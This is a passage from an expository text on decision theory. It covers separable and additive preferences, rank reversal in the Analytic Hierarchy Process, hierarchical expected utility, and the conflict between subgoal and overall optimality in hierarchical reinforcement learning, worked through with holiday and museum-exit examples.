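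A common shortcut is to rescale each goal from 0 for the worst available option to 1 for the best, as we did earlier with layers of preferences. Suppose Vienna scores 10 on culture and 2 on cheapness, the Dolomites 6 and 5, and the Tatras 0 and 7. After rescaling, the Dolomites lead with a total of 1.2, against 1 for each of the others. Now add an Antarctic cruise that scores 0 on culture and −13 on cheapness. The rescaled price differences between the original trips shrink to a quarter, and Vienna leads with 1.75 to the Dolomites' 1.5. Adding a trip she would never take has changed her choice from the Dolomites to Vienna. Like the distance between layers, the rescaled scores depend on which trips are on the list, so this method, like Borda's, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

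Self-driving cars choose a path by minimising a weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, as Kangyu Wang (2025) describes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible judgment about how to distribute risk. Wang's other example is the allocation of donated livers in the United States. One possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital, so the size of the penalty determines how much extra urgency offsets a given distance. Researchers simulated hundreds of such rules, discarded those that another rule beat on every count, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

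There may also be no exchange rate between the goals. Wang discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother, and considered neither option better. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement in what he could contribute to the war would make him prefer to join. If he still has no preference, the options were not equal, and his preferences are incomplete. A weighted sum cannot represent incomplete preferences, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger. Whatever its weights, a program that uses a weighted sum would therefore recommend one of the options or declare a tie, and its answer would not show that the student had no exchange rate between the goals.

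## Splitting one utility function into a tree of goals

An agent may know how she ranks complete packages without having a separate view of each goal. To give each goal its own utility function, she has to derive it from the overall ranking, and only some overall rankings allow this.

Suppose the holidaymaker gives four possible dinners in Vienna these utilities:

| | White wine | Red wine |
|---|---|---|
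| Fish | 10 | 4 |
| Beef | 5 | 9 |

A diner prefers white wine with fish and red wine with beef. "Wine" therefore has no utility function of its own, because white would have to be worth more than red with fish and less than red with beef. "Main course" has none either, since she prefers fish if the wine is white and beef if it is red.

Economists describe packages by factors, such as the wine or the hotel. They call a group of factors separable if the agent's ranking of what happens inside the group is the same whatever happens outside it. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, states the main theorem. Preferences are separable on a group M if and only if some function f of the factors in M satisfies

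u(x) = F(f(x in M), x outside M),

where F increases with f. The function f is the group's own utility function. To find it, we fix the factors outside the group at any levels we like and record how overall utility changes as the factors inside vary. If the group is separable, any other fixed levels would put the contents of the group in the same order.

Wine and main course together may be separable from the hotel even if the hotel is not separable from them. Suppose that a dinner worth f gives her an evening worth f + 6 if she stays in the centre, and 2f if she stays at a hotel whose terrace makes every dinner twice as enjoyable. She ranks the four dinners in the same order at both hotels, so "dinner" has a utility function. "Hotel" does not have one, because which hotel she prefers depends on the dinner. With fish and white wine she prefers the terrace, by 20 to 16, but with fish and red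 wine she prefers the centre, by 10 to 8.

Preferences are weakly separable with respect to a tree if every branch is a separable group, so that overall utility has the form F(f₁, f₂, ..., fₙ) with one function for each branch. They are additively separable if some utility function that represents them is a sum, v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + ... + vₙ(xₙ), with one term for each factor.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses "weakly separable" differently, for preferences in which each factor is separable on its own. This does not guarantee a utility function for a branch that contains several factors. In the book's example, someone prefers a central flat of 50 m² to a beach flat of 40 m² if both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat if both cost £400. Size, location and cost could still each be separable, because the two flats differ in both size and location. But a branch made up of size and location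 has no utility function, because which combination the person prefers depends on the cost.

Additive preferences are far easier to store than others. An agent whose utility depends on ten yes-or-no factors may need a separate utility for each of the 1,024 combinations. If her preferences are additive, 20 numbers are enough, one for having each factor and one for lacking it.

When separability fails, the book suggests, the listed factors may not capture everything the agent basically wants. The holidaymaker probably wants a dinner whose parts go together, which is a goal one level higher, and has no basic desire for white wine. *Separability*, an earlier version of the same chapter, describes a person who enjoys a glass of wine now and then but not every day, so the value of wine on Tuesday depends on whether they drink it on Monday and Wednesday. We could again merge the evenings into one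 factor, "the week's drinking". Merging enough factors always works, but if we have to merge all of them, we no longer have a tree of separate goals.

### Utility trees and budgets

Robert Strotz and W. M. Gorman developed the idea of a utility tree in the 1950s to describe consumers who divide their income among broad categories and then choose goods within each one. Gorman (1959), in *Separable Utility and Aggregation*, connected separability with the problem of treating many goods as one. Uzawa and Goldman (1964), in *A Note on Separability in Demand Analysis*, credit both men, among others, with introducing three concepts of separability, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for each.

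Suppose the holidaymaker has €300 for culture and food. If she spends m euros on museums, c euros on concerts and d euros on food, her overall utility is √(m × c) + 10√d, where √(m × c) is the value of the culture. Whatever she spends on culture, she should divide it equally between museums and concerts, because an equal split maximises m × c. A culture budget of y euros therefore buys culture worth y/2, and she can work this out without thinking about food. She then chooses y to maximise y/2 + 10√(300 − y). The best choice is y = 200, which leaves €100 each for museums, concerts and food.

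Bergstrom describes the same two stages for a shopper with a clothes budget. Separability makes it possible to delegate a branch. A friend who knew only the function √(m × c) and the budget could plan all the museums and concerts, but would need to know the main course to plan the wine.

Separability guarantees only that the rates of exchange between goods within a branch do not depend on goods outside it. How many museum visits the holidaymaker would give up for a concert does not depend on how much she eats. But the amount of food she would give up for a concert does depend on how many museums she visits, because in this example concerts are worth more to someone who also visits museums.

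### Goals that share a factor

In a tree, each factor lies in only one branch at any level, but many goals overlap. For example, "comfort" might cover the room and the dinners, while "going out" covers the dinners and the concerts. For both goals to have their own utility functions, the agent's preferences must have much more structure than either goal requires alone.

Suppose a better room, an extra dinner and an extra concert would be equally good additions to the holiday. Because comfort is separable, she would swap the better room for the dinner whether or not she had the concert. Going out is also separable, so she would swap the dinner for the concert in either room.

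If she has none of the three, the room is as good as the dinner, which is as good as the concert. Suppose instead that she has the room and the dinner. She could exchange the dinner for the concert and then the room for the dinner, which leaves her with the dinner and the concert. Neither exchange makes her better or worse off, so the room is as good as the concert whether or not she also has the dinner. The room and the concert therefore behave like a separable group, although we assumed nothing about that pair.

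Gorman proved the general result in 1968. If two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, overall utility has the form

F(a(factors only in the first) + b(shared factors) + c(factors only in the second), everything else).

The theorem assumes that the factors vary continuously, that each of them matters, and that the groups are strictly separable. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which the groups are only nonstrictly separable and the theorem fails. Roughly, under nonstrict separability, a change outside a group can turn a preference inside it into indifference but cannot reverse it.

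An agent whose goals form a tree can combine their values in almost any way, such as by multiplying them or taking the lowest. But if her goals partly overlap and each has its own utility function, her ranking of everything they cover has to be additive. If comfort, going out and other overlapping goals all seem to have values of their own, she should check whether she accepts such a ranking. If she doesn't, at least one of those values depends on something outside its goal.

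### From separable to additive

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, for three or more factors that matter to the agent, preferences are additive if and only if every group of factors is separable. With two factors, that is not enough. Bergstrom shows this with a utility function that we can apply to days in Vienna, d, and concerts, k:

u = d + k + dk².

More days are always better and so are more concerts, so both factors are separable. But consider these values:

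- One day with one concert is worth 3, the same as three days with none.
- Three days with two concerts are worth 17, the same as eight days with one.

If her preferences were additive, we could write each side of these equalities as a sum and add the equalities together. The values of three days and of one concert would appear on both sides and cancel. One day with two concerts would then have to be as good as eight days with none, but their utilities are 7 and 8.

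The condition she breaks is called double cancellation. Let a, b and c be levels of one factor and p, q and r levels of the other. If (a, p) is at least as good as (b, q), and (b, r) is at least as good as (c, p), then (a, r) must be at least as good as (c, q). Debreu showed that, for two factors, preferences are additive exactly when this holds. A utility function with a product term can still represent additive preferences. For example, 1 + d + k + dk equals (1 + d)(1 + k), and its logarithm is a sum that ranks all packages in the same order.

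To see why a third factor makes the extra condition unnecessary, suppose she also cares about the money she has left, and every group of the three factors is separable. Let P be the amount of money that offsets the difference between one concert and none. As before, one day with one concert is as good as three days with none, which is as good as three days with one concert and P less money. So with one concert, the two extra days are worth P to her. Because days and money form a separable group, those two days are worth P however many concerts she attends.

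For her, one day and two concerts are as good as three days, two concerts and P less money. By the second equality in the list, they are also as good as eight days, one concert and P less money, and therefore as good as eight days, no concerts and her original amount of money. So separability implies double cancellation. Ranking days and concerts by d + k + dk² violates double cancellation, so someone who ranks them this way can't also care about money in a way that leaves every group separable.

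The argument works only if some sum of money exactly offsets the concert, so Debreu's theorem assumes that the factors vary continuously. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mentions a further condition only for cases with uncountably many combinations, but its statement without a further condition is false for some finite cases, as the next example shows.

Bergstrom also assumes that anything inside a group can occur with anything outside it. This is doubtful in a real hierarchy, where booking the mountain hut may rule out the opera. *The Separability Theorems* (2017), a chapter of John Broome's *Weighing Goods*, likewise warns that the published proofs depend on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts.

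Bergstrom shows that when preferences over continuous factors are additive, the functions vᵢ are unique up to a change from vᵢ to avᵢ + bᵢ, with the same positive a for every factor. All the goals therefore share a unit, and the agent's choices between sure packages are enough to find it.

This unit need not match her attitude to risk. With logarithms to base 2, log(1 + d) + log(1 + k) is 0 for no days and no concerts, 2 for one of each, and 4 for three of each, so one of each lies exactly halfway between the extremes. But an agent with the same preferences over sure packages may have (1 + d)(1 + k) as her utility function for lotteries, which gives values of 1, 4 and 16. She would much prefer a coin toss between the extremes, whose expected utility is 8.5, to one of each for certain.

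### Five yes-or-no goals

Many goals are either achieved or not, so an agent can't offset one with a small amount of another. Suppose the holidaymaker's ranking of bundles of activities satisfies strict independence for sets, which means that adding the same activity to two bundles never changes their order. Every group of activities is then separable. Does it follow that each activity can be given a weight so that she always prefers the bundle with the larger total?

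Bruno de Finetti asked an equivalent question in 1931 about judgments that one event is more probable than another. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg answered it in 1959: suitable weights always exist for a ranking without ties of four or fewer items, but may not exist for five. *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability* (Conder and Slinko, 2004) reproduces their counterexample and gives a way to construct others, which we can use to build a complete case.

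Give the opera 10 points, the spa 8, a museum 6, a boat trip 5 and the zoo 3. There are 32 bundles, counting the empty one, and 496 pairs of bundles. The points put one bundle ahead in 487 of these pairs. The other nine are ties, and all of them come from these four:

- opera and museum, against spa, boat trip and zoo (16 points each);
- spa and boat trip, against opera and zoo (13 each);
- spa and zoo, against museum and boat trip (11 each);
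- boat trip and zoo, against the spa alone (8 each).

The other five ties add the same activities to both sides of one of these four. Suppose she ranks bundles by their points whenever the points differ. In each of the four ties, she strictly prefers the bundle on the left, and she keeps that preference when we add the same activities to both sides. Her ranking of the 32 bundles is then complete and transitive, and it satisfies independence because the order of any two bundles depends only on the activities in which they differ.

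No weights fit this ranking. Together, the four bundles on the left contain the opera and the museum once each, and the spa, the boat trip and the zoo twice each. The four bundles on the right contain the same, so the two sides have the same total weight, whatever the weights are. But if the weights represented her preferences, each bundle on the left would outweigh the one paired with it, and the left side would have the larger total.

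| Factors | Does separability of every group guarantee additive preferences? |
|---|---|
| Two, continuous | No, double cancellation is also necessary |
| Three or more, continuous | Yes |
| Up to four, yes-or-no | Yes |
| Five or more, yes-or-no | No |

The rows for yes-or-no factors assume that the ranking has no ties and that each item improves a bundle.

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the conditions that exclude every such case. Each condition forbids a set of comparisons whose two sides contain the same items overall, as the four above do, where a comparison may be counted more than once. The list of conditions is infinite, but for five items it is enough to check sets of up to four different comparisons, and for six items, sets of up to five. Peter Fishburn conjectured that n − 1 would always be enough for n items. Conder and Slinko disproved this by finding rankings of seven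 items that pass every test with up to six different comparisons but that no weights can produce.

However, an analyst who modelled the holidaymaker's preferences with points of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 3 would never reverse any of them. His only errors would be nine ties where she has a preference. In a case like this, additive weights approximate the ranking well, even though no set of weights reproduces it exactly.

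### Uncertain outcomes in a tree

The theorems above concern packages that are certain. Under uncertainty, an agent with a tree of goals can combine the goals and then average over the possible outcomes, or average within each goal and then combine the results. Ke and Zhang (2024), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, propose hierarchical expected utility, a model that covers both orders.

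Their hierarchy is a collection of groups of factors. It includes the group of all the factors, and any two groups in it are either nested or disjoint. These groups therefore form a tree. We evaluate a lottery p from the bottom of the tree upwards. The value of a group A is

U_A(p | x) = E[u_A(x, y, U_B(p | x, y), U_C(p | x, y), ...)].

Here B, C and so on are the largest groups inside A, and y is the outcome of the factors in A that are in none of these smaller groups. x is the outcome of any factors the agent has already considered higher up the tree. For each possible y, the agent works out what the smaller groups are worth given x and y, combines those values with y using the function u_A, and takes the average (E) over y. If A has no factors of its own, there is nothing to average over, and u_A combines only the values of the smaller groups.

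One of Ke and Zhang's examples has two branches. We can call them culture and nature, and score each from 0 to 100. The value of each branch is the expected square root of its score, so the decision maker is averse to risk within a branch. At the top, she squares the two values and adds them. A trip that is certain to score 100 on culture and 0 on nature has branch values of 10 and 0, so it is worth 10² + 0² = 100. A trip with the two scores reversed is also worth 100.

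Suppose a coin toss decides between the two trips. Culture then has an equal chance of scoring 100 or 0, so its branch value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and nature's is also 5. The coin toss is worth 5² + 5² = 50. She is indifferent between the trips but strongly prefers either one to a coin toss between them, which violates the independence axiom. This happens because she evaluates each branch separately and so ignores that one of them is certain to score 100.

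If she added the branch values without squaring them, each trip would be worth 10 and the coin toss 5 + 5 = 10, as the axiom requires. By Harsanyi's theorem, adding is the only way to satisfy the axiom when separate branches each follow expected utility and the overall ranking agrees with the branches whenever they all agree.

Conditional evaluation can break the axiom too. In another of Ke and Zhang's examples, the agent evaluates the second factor given the first. A sure package (a, b) is worth a + b to her. If b is still uncertain once she knows a, she replaces it with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount she finds as good as the gamble, using square roots as before. She prefers (0, 0), worth 0, to (−½, ¼), worth −¼. But mixing each of them half and half with (0, 4) reverses her preference. The first mixture is worth only 1 to her, because a is 0 either way and she faces a gamble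 between 0 and 4 on b. The second is worth 1.875, the average of −¼ and 4, because once she knows a, she also knows b.

Ke and Zhang require independence for lotteries that vary in a single factor. It may fail when lotteries vary in more than one factor, and some agents may want to violate it. For example, a policymaker who can give a benefit to only one of two people may prefer to toss a coin because it gives both a chance.

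There is evidence that people do treat branches separately when they would do better to combine them. Ke and Zhang cite experiments by Tversky and Kahneman and by Rabin and Weizsäcker, in which people made two choices that together determined their payment:

- A: gain $2.40 for certain, or B: a 25 per cent chance of gaining $10.
- C: lose $7.50 for certain, or D: a 75 per cent chance of losing $10.

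At least 28 per cent chose A and D. Together, A and D give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $2.40 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $7.60. B and C together give a 25 per cent chance of gaining $2.50 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $7.50, which is ten cents better whether the person gains or loses. Each choice is understandable on its own, A as caution about gains and D as risk-taking over losses.

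Ke and Zhang prove that an agent who adds up the certainty equivalents of several branches of income avoids all such mistakes only if she chooses as she would with all her income in a single branch. When the branches are statistically independent, as they were here, she also avoids them if her aversion to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much money she has.

An observer who knows the tree can recover the utility functions from choices, to the usual extent. If a group has factors of its own, its function is unique up to the choice of unit and zero, with the other arguments fixed. If the top group only combines its branches, the observer can recover only the order of its function's values. The tree itself may not be unique. If an agent maximises expected utility and her utility function is a sum over the factors, trees of every shape fit her choices equally well. Ke and Zhang prove that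 a rule favouring separate evaluation wherever possible always picks out one "canonical" hierarchy. For the additive agent, this hierarchy gives each factor its own branch.

*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026), a revision, renames the model, describes its trees differently, and changes the rule for choosing among them. The new rule prefers the shallowest tree and then the one with the largest groups. Like the old rule, it selects a unique tree, but it puts all of the additive agent's factors into a single group. She now has one goal instead of one per factor, even though her preferences are the same in both versions, so the tree for such an agent is partly a convention of the observer.

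### How people set the weights

Even an agent with additive preferences has to find her weights, and people usually do this by judging importance directly. These judgments can be checked against a weighted sum. Suppose a company has three objectives with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a policy has weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 under them. The policy's importance for the overall goal is then 0.2 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.28, so a manager who directly judges it to be 0.4 is inconsistent with these weights.

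*Allocation of Importance in a Hierarchial Goal Structure*, the 1973 experiment on company policies, found that the weighted sum failed when people had to judge remote, indirect goals. This favours asking people only about neighbouring levels and multiplying the results. But if direct judgments across several levels are unreliable, they are also a poor check on the product.

How an analyst draws the tree also affects the weights. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the danger of counting the same consideration twice with a list of pros and cons for two flats. The central flat gets +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, for a total of −2. The suburban flat gets −2, +3 and −1, for a total of 0, so it wins. Suppose the list also includes "short commute" and "can get up later", each worth +1 to the central flat and −1 to the suburban flat. The totals become 0 and −2, and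 the central flat wins, even though both new items are consequences of location, which was already on the list.

In 1988 Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported that people gave a goal more total weight when it was split into parts than when it was left whole. If the parts do not repeat one another, splitting a goal should leave its total weight unchanged.

A small increase in one goal's weight can change a decision. Suppose that Vienna scores 10 on culture, 0 on quiet and 2 on cheapness, and the Dolomites score 2, 8 and 5. With equal weights, the Dolomites win by 5 to 4. If culture's weight rises from 33 to 41 per cent and the other two goals share the rest equally, Vienna wins. Someone who gave equal weight to every item at the bottom of the tree would raise culture's weight to 60 per cent by splitting it into museums, concerts and architecture.

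The extra weight that a goal gets when it is described in more detail may reflect reasons people had overlooked. But the goals without details presumably have overlooked reasons too, so the weights still depend on where the analyst happened to add detail. It is better to split every goal to a similar depth, or to ask for weights with several different trees and see whether the decision stays the same.

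### Rank reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process

The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, is a widely used method for combining judgments at each level of a hierarchy into one set of scores. People compare options two at a time under each criterion and say how many times better one is than the other. The method converts these ratios into scores that add up to 1 under each criterion. It calculates weights for the criteria in the same way, from comparisons of their importance, and multiplies the weights down the tree.

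In 1983 Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example with three equally important criteria and three options, whose merits stand in these ratios:

| Criterion | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Second | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Third | 8 | 9 | 1 | 18 |

Dividing each number by the sum of its row gives A scores of 1/11, 9/11 and 8/18, which average 0.45. B's scores of 9/11, 1/11 and 9/18 average 0.47. C averages 0.08, so B is the best option.

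Adding a fourth option, D, that is an exact copy of B makes the row sums 20, 12 and 27. A's scores are now 1/20, 9/12 and 8/27, which average 0.37, while B and D each score 9/20, 1/12 and 9/27, which average 0.29. A has overtaken B, although nobody has changed any judgment about either.

The copy shrinks the scores most where B is strong. A's and B's scores fall by 45 per cent under the first criterion, but by only about 8 per cent under the second, where A is far better. Keeping the weights equal therefore makes the second criterion count for more. If we multiplied the weights by 20/11, 12/11 and 27/18 to offset the new sums, B would stay ahead.

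Saaty and other defenders of the method replied that such reversals can be legitimate, because the worth of an option may depend on what else is available, and a copy makes an option less distinctive. A hat, for example, may lose some of its appeal when the shop has a shelf full of identical ones. But someone choosing where to build a hospital has no reason to think less of a site because an equally good one has turned up, and the method reverses the ranking in both cases. An agent who values rarity could include it among her criteria, and then it would affect the result only as much as she wants.

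Belton and Gear proposed giving the best option under each criterion a score of 1 instead of making the scores add up to 1. A then has a total of 1/9 + 1 + 8/9 = 2, and B has 1 + 1/9 + 1, or about 2.11. Adding a copy of an option doesn't change these totals, but adding a new option that is best under some criterion does. Suppose option E stands at 18 on the first criterion and at 1 on the others. B's score on the first criterion falls from 1 to 1/2, and its total falls to 1.61, while A's total is still 1.94. Adding E therefore puts A ahead of B, even though E's own total of 1.22 is too low for anyone to choose it.

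In both versions, as with the Antarctic cruise, the list of options sets the unit for each criterion. Weights based on trade-offs between fixed amounts don't depend on that list. If the agent trades the points in the table one for one, B scores 19 and A scores 18, and adding a new option changes neither total.

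## Subgoals pursued one after another

A visitor in a museum who wants to catch a tram must first leave the room she is in. Leaving the room is a subgoal because it is a step towards her end. Suppose the room has two doors:

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the tram stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Far | 4 | 3 | 7 |

She takes the near door and walks 12 steps if she looks for the quickest way out of the room, but takes the far door and walks 7 if she looks for the quickest way to the tram stop. She ranks the doors in opposite orders, although she counts steps both times and knows all the distances.

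### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

Computer scientists met this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state the program might be in. To make learning faster, a programmer can divide a task into subtasks, so that the program learns a policy for each one. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, defines two standards for the result:

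- A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy achieves a higher total reward.
- A policy is recursively optimal if its part for each subtask is the best by that subtask's own measure, given the policies for the subtasks beneath it.

A subtask's own measure is the reward the program collects during it, plus a "pseudo-reward" that the programmer attaches to the states in which the subtask can end. Suppose each step in the museum has a reward of −1 and both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0. For the subtask "leave the room", the near door scores −2 and the far door −4. The recursively optimal policy therefore takes the near door, while the hierarchically optimal policy takes the far one.

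Even a hierarchically optimal policy may not be the best possible. Suppose the visitor could reach the tram in 5 steps by climbing out of a window, but her plan allows only doors. The best policy that fits the plan still takes 7 steps.

Dietterich's example is a robot that has to get from one room to a goal in the next in as few moves as possible. Two doors connect the rooms. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. A robot that leaves the first room by the shortest path uses the lower door from some starting points, although the upper door would always give a shorter route to the goal.

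A badly defined subtask can prevent the robot from ever reaching the goal, not just lengthen its route. Suppose the subtask for the second room counts as complete when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. Unless the robot is already close to the goal, the shortest way to complete this subtask is to go back through a door. The robot then leaves the first room again and repeats this cycle forever, even though it completes every subtask in the fewest possible moves.

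A designer might accept recursive optimality because it lets the program solve each subtask without knowing what comes before or after it. The program can then use one solution for "leave the room" whatever the destination. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a compromise in which the designer adds selected facts about the wider task, such as the destination, to the subtask's description. The program then learns a separate way out for each destination, which takes more learning but avoids the detour.

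Recursive optimality may also leave the total number of steps undetermined. If both doors were 3 steps away, either would be optimal for leaving the room, but the totals would be 13 and 6 steps. Dietterich's algorithm breaks such ties using a fixed order of the actions, which makes the policy unique but not necessarily good. An agent's indifference between two ways of reaching a subgoal is therefore no evidence that it is indifferent between the plans they belong to.

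### When the quickest exit is also the best

With two doors, the local and global choices conflict when the far door takes extra steps to reach but saves more than that afterward. Here the far door is 2 steps farther away but saves 7 steps afterward, so the visitor who takes the near door walks 5 steps more than necessary.

A conflict can arise only if the subtask can end with her in at least two different positions. If the room had only one door, the walk from there to the tram stop would be the same whichever route she took to the door, so the shortest path to the door would also be part of the shortest journey.

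Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, use the general principle. If the value of a choice u in a state ω has the form

Q(ω, u) = Q₁(ω, u) + Q₂(ω),

then the choice that maximises Q₁ also maximises Q, because Q₂ adds the same amount to every choice. Let Q₁ be the reward up to the end of the subtask and Q₂ everything after it. If the agent's choices don't affect the state in which the subtask ends, she can ignore Q₂.

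Their example is a taxi that picks up passengers on a grid. Driving to a given address always ends with the taxi at that address, so the shortest route is best. But if fuel is limited, two routes to the same address can leave different amounts in the tank, and the best choice depends on what the driver will do next. Two ways of reaching a subgoal are therefore equivalent only if their end states match in everything that matters later.

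More exits make a conflict more likely. Suppose the distance to each door and the distance from it to the tram stop are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that the nearest door does not give the shortest journey is then 25 per cent for two doors, about 36 per cent for three and about 43 per cent for four. This probability approaches 1 as the number of doors grows, because the nearest door is, on average, no closer to the tram stop than the others. In real buildings the two distances may be related, which can make conflicts rarer or more common.

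### Valuing each exit by what can follow

The conflict disappears if the visitor applies the maximum rule for valuing a goal to the doors, so that each door's value is that of the best journey available from it. The near door gets −10 and the far door −3. Leaving by the near door then scores −2 − 10 = −12 and leaving by the far door scores −4 − 3 = −7, so the best way to leave the room is also the best way to start the journey. In Dietterich's example, pseudo-rewards of −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one make the recursively optimal policy hierarchically optimal.

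Adding the same number to both values doesn't change which door she should take, so she could also give the near door 0 and the far door 7. But she needs cardinal values, because knowing only which door is the better place to be is not enough. If the near door is 1 step away and the far door 9, the tram is 11 steps away through the near door and 12 through the far one, so she should take the near door even though the far one is closer to the tram.

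Finding these values can take as much work as solving the whole problem. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, works out the best policy for each subtask, revises the guesses based on the results, and repeats. Dean and Lin proved that the method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but because it solves the subtasks many times, it is not always faster than solving the problem without the hierarchy. In his experiments, Dietterich usually gave acceptable end states a value of 0 and all others a large penalty, such as −100. This prevents the program from ending a subtask in failure, but it doesn't distinguish between acceptable end states.

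Marthi and colleagues have the program pass the values down the hierarchy as it runs. They start from a division of the value of each choice into three parts:

| First step towards | Reward for that step | Reward from then until the exit | Reward after the exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | −1 | −1 | −10 | −12 |
| Far door | −1 | −3 | −3 | −7 |

Dietterich's method leaves out the reward after the exit, except for any pseudo-reward the programmer has supplied. Learning this later reward directly is difficult because it may depend on almost everything that happens after the exit. Marthi and colleagues instead estimate how likely each choice is to lead to each exit, and take each exit's value from the calculation for the level above.

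They tested this on a six-by-six grid with two passengers, which has 15,552 states. The program that ignored what followed each subtask learned a slightly worse policy than the others. It counted the full fare but not the long drive back to the next passenger, so it drove generous passengers to remote places too often.

An agent can ignore some things that affect her future. Marthi and colleagues mention a taxi driver who owns shares. The stock market affects how well off she will be at the end of a trip, but her route does not affect the stock market. She can therefore ignore the market when choosing a route if its effect on her future simply adds to the effect of everything else. She could not ignore it if the price of her shares determined where she would drive next, since a good position for one destination may be a bad one for another.

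### Why a subgoal has no fixed value

Suppose the visitor wants to go to a café instead, which is 1 step from the near door and 8 from the far one. The total is now 3 steps by the near door and 12 by the far one, so the near door is better. The value of leaving by a given door depends on which subgoal comes next, so "door", like "wine" in the dinner example, has no utility function of its own.

If she hasn't decided where to go, her beliefs about her own later choice matter too. Suppose she will go to the tram with probability p and to the café otherwise. Her expected walk is 3 + 9p steps through the near door and 12 − 5p through the far door, so she should take the near door if p is below about 0.64.

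In Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, instrumental value is a nonlocal property of an event, because it depends on the event's real or expected future. Adding up the instrumental values of several events can therefore count the same benefit more than once. If catching a tram is worth 20 to someone, and leaving the room, reaching the stop and buying a ticket are all necessary to catch it, each step has an instrumental value of 20. These values add up to 60, although that person gains only 20.

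Dietterich's method avoids this by assigning each reward to only one part of the plan. In his example, a taxi is one move from a passenger, every action has a reward of −1, and delivering the passenger adds 20. Driving to the passenger contributes −1, and picking her up contributes another −1. The rest of the plan contributes 12, which is the 20 for the delivery minus 8 for the actions it takes. The three parts add up to 10, the value of the whole plan.

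### Do subgoals carry implicit constraints?

John Wentworth and David Lorell claim that instrumental goals carry implicit constraints, because anyone who pursues a subgoal as part of a plan also has a reason not to spoil the rest of the plan. On their view, "leave the room" is short for "leave the room without making the tram much harder to reach", so the visitor who takes the near door has misunderstood her own subgoal.

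This describes a sensible person well, but constraints are a rough substitute for the values of the exits. The constraint "Leave by a door with no more than 5 steps left to walk" gives the right answer in the original example, but if the far door were 30 steps away, the visitor would walk 33 steps instead of 12. The visitor has to know the value of each door to know when to relax the constraint.

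The claim also assumes that whatever pursues the subgoal has access to the rest of the plan. The robot's subtask gives both doors a pseudo-reward of 0, so it doesn't reflect how far each door is from the goal. Similarly, a person who delegates a subgoal may forget to mention its purpose. The subgoal's place in the plan determines the constraints, but they affect behaviour only if someone passes them on.

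Subgoals may also become out of date. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2011) describes a program that flies simulated military aircraft. It counts the planes in the area and chooses a defensive attack if the enemy has more. If an enemy plane then flees and the numbers become equal, the program should switch to an offensive attack, but it may keep using the old count. This is a failure of contradictory beliefs rather than conflicting preferences, but from outside it looks much like a conflict of preferences because the program pursues a subtask that no longer serves its higher goal.

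An observer may find it hard to tell a mistaken belief from a separate aim. Suppose a robot must store object A. The top level of its program commands it to grip A. A lower level finds that object B is in the way, and a level below that gets the task of gripping B. Before the robot grips B, it turns on a radio.

In one version of the program, the lowest level has the single goal of gripping B, and its list of methods wrongly includes turning on the radio. In another version, the lowest level has two goals, gripping B and enjoyment, and turning on the radio serves the goal of enjoyment. The label "enjoyment" does not show that the robot enjoys anything. The robot could behave the same way under either version. But if the program can learn from experience, evidence that the radio never loosens B should stop the first version from using it and would not affect the second version.

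It is less clear whether the second robot as a whole has the goal of playing the radio. If another part of the program reviewed its performance and removed the enjoyment goal, that would be a reason to say the system's only goal was storage. If the reviewing part kept the goal, there would be a stronger case for counting the radio among the system's goals, much as a company may accept that its staff want more than to serve the shareholders. Without a review, several descriptions of the system's goals fit equally well. The more a part of the robot resembles an independent being, the more natural it is to describe the robot as an agent composed of agents.

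### Choices of means that frustrate choices of ends

Philosophers have proposed standards that do not involve rewards. Ahmed, in *Rational choice*, bases his on what an agent would choose if she could pick the final outcome directly. In one of his examples, one restaurant serves egg, ham and tuna sandwiches, and another serves ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches and salad. If you would choose only salad from everything on offer but go to the first restaurant, the means you chose has kept you from the end you would have chosen.

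To state this generally, let T be a tree of successive decisions and T* the set of all outcomes it contains. C(T*) is the set of outcomes the agent would be willing to take in a direct choice from T*. C*(T) is the set of outcomes she might reach by making her own choices at each point of the tree. Her choices are rational in Ahmed's sense if, for every possible tree T,

C*(T) ⊆ C(T*).

This means she never ends up with something she would have rejected at the start. The basic definition covers only cases in which her choices alone determine the outcome.

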